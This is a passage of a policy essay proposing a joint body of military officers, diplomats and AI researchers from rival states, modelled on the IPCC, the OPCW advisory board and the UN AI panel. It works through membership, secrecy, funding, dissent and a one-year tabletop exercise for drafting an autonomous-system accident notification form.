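In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that AI researchers organise part of this themselves through NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. Bommasani treats agreeing on what evidence shows as a separate task from producing or summarising it, and argues that no established institution performs that task for AI policy.

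He proposes three trials. A working group would meet throughout the year, a special track would invite papers that try to settle disagreements, and the conference would hold debates and survey researchers before and after the event. The trials might start with which tests of AI models to trust, or with how much computing power should make a model subject to a rule.

The IPCC's procedure would be valuable for military AI too. The scientists who write its reports argue until they agree instead of voting, and where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the evidence. Under this rule, diplomats in a joint body could soften the description of a weapon's error rate but not change the rate itself.

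Bommasani concedes that a search for consensus can push aside extreme possibilities, because experts agree more easily about expected outcomes. This would be a serious fault in a body concerned with accidental war, so the body should report the worst outcome that any member considers plausible, along with that member's reasons.

A conference also has limits. AI companies help fund NeurIPS, and Bommasani expects many researchers to say that policy is none of its business. A conference could judge whether the published experiments on escalation are sound, but it could not test a classified system or say how a ship's crew would use one. Fujimoto and Benz cite the proposal with approval and suggest ground rules for researchers and arms control experts, who should state their goals, agree on a set of facts, be open about disagreements and make sure they understand joint results the same way. Officers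 would need to join in on the same terms.

### Choosing the task and the members

A joint body could have a narrow task with a deadline, which makes it easy to see whether it has succeeded, or a permanent mandate, which lets it keep its knowledge up to date. The OPCW uses both. Under its *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the director-general can set up a group with one subject and a time limit. These groups often last two years and include outside experts, according to Hotchkiss and Clapham.

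One such group studied AI, meeting for three days each in April, June and September 2025, and published the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) the following March. Its members concluded that AI changes too fast for one time-limited assessment to be enough. A joint body could likewise have a small permanent core that sets up temporary groups.

**Appointing members.** States nominate candidates for the OPCW's board, and the director-general chooses 25, taking account of their regions and scientific fields. The UN used an open call for its AI panel. The secretary-general picked 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them.

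It makes sense for governments to nominate officers and diplomats, who could hardly take part without their permission. An open call gives researchers more independence. A joint body could use both methods, with an outside committee choosing the researchers.

The UN panel allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer, and the joint body should also copy at least the limit on employers. Shaw and colleagues describe the leading AI laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. The body would need people from those laboratories, but no single company should fill half the researchers' seats.

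**Serving or retired officers.** The OPCW's rules allow board members from "defence and military organisations". The UK government announced one such member, Dr Govan of its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, who joined in January 2020 in a personal capacity. Acting in a personal capacity is easier for a scientist than for an officer in a chain of command.

Serving officers are the better choice if the body writes instructions for people on duty, and retired officers are better if it criticises policy or meets a rival unofficially. The body could make retired officers its members and invite serving ones to exercises, where they can show what they would do without having to state their government's policy.

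### Secrets and money

**Access to information.** Members of the OPCW's board sign individual secrecy agreements and meet behind closed doors, and only specially cleared staff may support meetings that use confidential information. This works partly because states have already agreed to give the organisation such information. Two rivals with no treaty would need a more cautious system with three levels:

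- Anyone could read the body's methods and general findings, which would also give academic members something to publish.
- Members alone could read drafts and the records of exercises.
- Each government would keep its weapons data at home, run agreed tests there and share only the results.

Rivals would have to take those results partly on trust. That is less of a problem for a notification form than for a treaty limit, which is a reason to start with the form.

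**Funding.** Regular contributions from member states provide steady income but require an agreement on who pays what. Voluntary gifts can arrive sooner but are less dependable. They can also raise suspicion, which the UN panel reduces by making its donors public. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* lists appeals for voluntary contributions to the board's trust fund in 2015, 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2022.

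Rivals can share costs without a broad political agreement. The European Union and the United States paid for the OPCW's work on AI, and China hosted the second meeting in Shanghai. Microsoft and seven countries support the technology programme that produced UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (2025), but corporate money would be harder to defend in a body that judged AI products. In a US-China group, each side could pay its own members, and a third country could pay for the small permanent staff so that neither rival could close the office by withholding money.

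### Dissent, and who must answer

**Recording dissent.** The OPCW's board seeks consensus, but if members cannot agree on a conclusion, its report must reflect minority views "as appropriate". Temporary groups have stronger protection, because the board may comment on a group's report but must attach the original to its own annual report "without modification".

The UN panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. This lets 40 people publish quickly, but readers cannot tell which findings some of them rejected. A joint body should at least record disagreement by profession. If the researchers think a form is clear but the officers doubt that a tired crew could complete it, a diplomat needs to know about the disagreement before offering the form to the other side.

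The board's rules do not require the OPCW's director-general to reply to its reports. The director-general has replied in writing to many of them, once within 26 days, but the organisation's list of documents shows no replies to the reports from the board's 2024 and 2025 sessions. The UN panel's co-chairs can address the General Assembly twice a year, but no government has to respond.

A joint body's founding document should name one official in each government who must accept, reject or amend every recommendation within, say, 60 days. Governments may dislike putting a refusal in writing, but they would probably find it easier if the reply could stay confidential for a year.

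### An illustration: one form in one year

In February 2024 IAP, a network of science academies, tested a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention before one existed. It brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste for two days, where they discussed how AI affects biosecurity and wrote a report as if they were the convention's scientific advisers.

Officers, diplomats and AI researchers could run a similar trial of a notification form. Fujimoto and Benz argue that governments should agree on how to communicate about AI accidents before they deploy autonomous weapons, and a form would be a modest start.

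In an invented example, two rival countries, Blue and Red, each send two officers, two diplomats and two AI researchers to a joint body. The 12 members have a year to write a one-page form that either country can use to tell the other about an accident involving an autonomous system.

| Quarter | Officers | Diplomats | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | List accidents that their own forces would mistake for an attack | Agree on the form's scope and on who will answer the final report | List what a duty officer could know about each accident within five minutes |
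| Second | Remove questions that a duty officer could not answer | Draft the form in both languages | Define the technical terms and write test cases |
| Third | Play the duty officers in an exercise | Play the two foreign ministries and note which words cause arguments | Supply the invented sensor data and time each message |
| Fourth | Judge whether their forces could use the form | Send it to both governments and collect the replies | Test the revised wording on new readers and publish the results |

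The most important question on the form would be "Did anyone order this action?", with boxes for "yes", "no" and "not yet known". Without the third box, a sender who didn't yet know would have to guess or wait.

In the third quarter, the group holds a tabletop exercise, a staged crisis that people play out in a meeting room without real forces:

1. At 02:10 one of Blue's uncrewed patrol boats turns towards a Red frigate 12 nautical miles away. At 30 knots it will arrive in 24 minutes.
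2. At 02:14 Blue's duty officer notices. Another headquarters might have ordered the turn, so the officer ticks "not yet known" and sends the form at 02:19.
3. By 02:22 Red's duty officer has understood it. Three minutes later Red's surveillance software reports a second boat.
4. The second boat is a false alarm, because two radars have picked up the same vessel. But the form mentioned only one boat, and Red's team may suspect that Blue is using an accident report to hide an attack.
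5. Red has nine minutes left. Its team can compare the radar tracks, ask Blue how many boats it has in the area or prepare to fire. The researchers record what the team chooses and why.

If Red's team prepares to fire because the form had no space for the number of boats, the members add that space and repeat the exercise with new players. In some rounds, the organisers should secretly tell Blue that the attack is real and the form is a lie. Red can't detect the lie from any form alone, but the exercise would show whether Red asks for evidence, such as a visible change of course, before it relaxes.

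The group should set its measures of success before the exercise begins:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to send | From when the sender's duty officer learns of the accident until the form leaves | 5 minutes |
| Time to understand | From when the form arrives until the reader can say what happened, whether anyone ordered it and what the sender is doing | 3 minutes |
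| Rate of misreading | Share of readers who take a reported accident for an attack | Under 5% |

A few rounds of an exercise are not enough to measure the misreading rate, so in the fourth quarter the researchers would give the form to students at military colleges. Suppose 9 of 60 students misread the first version and 3 of another 60 misread the second. The rate has fallen from 15% to 5%, but if the two versions were equally clear, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. With 200 readers for each version and the same rates, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in 500.

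Because participants would know that no ship was in danger, even a good result could show only that the wording is clear, not that a government would send the form during a real crisis.

### Signs of failure

The first warning would be that neither official answers the group's report within 60 days. The members should then stop drafting and ask why. They may have solved a problem that neither government cares about, or the officials may lack the authority to reply.

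Members of a profession can also attend every meeting and contribute nothing. Attendance lists wouldn't show this, so the staff should record who proposed each change to the text. If the form has been changed 40 times and no officer proposed any of the changes, the officers' presence is probably only symbolic. Holding a meeting at a naval base, where officers can demonstrate what happens on a night watch, may be enough to fix this.

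Shifting definitions are harder to notice. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* points out that existing treaties do not distinguish older autonomous weapons from those that depend on modern AI. This makes it easy for governments to choose definitions that exempt their own systems. For instance, Blue's navy might buy a fleet of boats with an override switch, and Blue might soon afterwards suggest that the form should cover only boats that no human can override.

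The group could guard against this by choosing 20 sample systems on its first day and recording which of them the form covers. After every change to the definition, the researchers would check the same 20 again. If a system were no longer covered, whoever proposed the change would have to give a reason that applied equally to the other side's weapons.

### If a major power stays away

A joint body should appoint members as individuals rather than as government representatives, so that researchers and retired officers from a country that does not join can still take part if their own laws allow it. The UN's AI panel does this, and two of its 40 members are American even though the United States objects to the panel. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," an American representative said, according to Inquirer. The OPCW's board, by contrast, accepts only citizens of member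 states.

The remaining states could test the form among themselves, especially where their ships or aircraft often meet. They could also publish it in the absent power's language and keep a place open for its officers. Like the seismologists' network, the form would then be ready if that government later decided to take part.

But the group would receive no warnings from the absent power, and it could not be sure how that country's officers would interpret the warnings it sent. If the United States stayed away, China could still use the form to tell an American ship about a runaway drone, but the crew would be seeing the form for the first time during an emergency. In every test, the researchers should therefore include people who have never seen the form, and simplify it until those people understand it almost as quickly as the members do.
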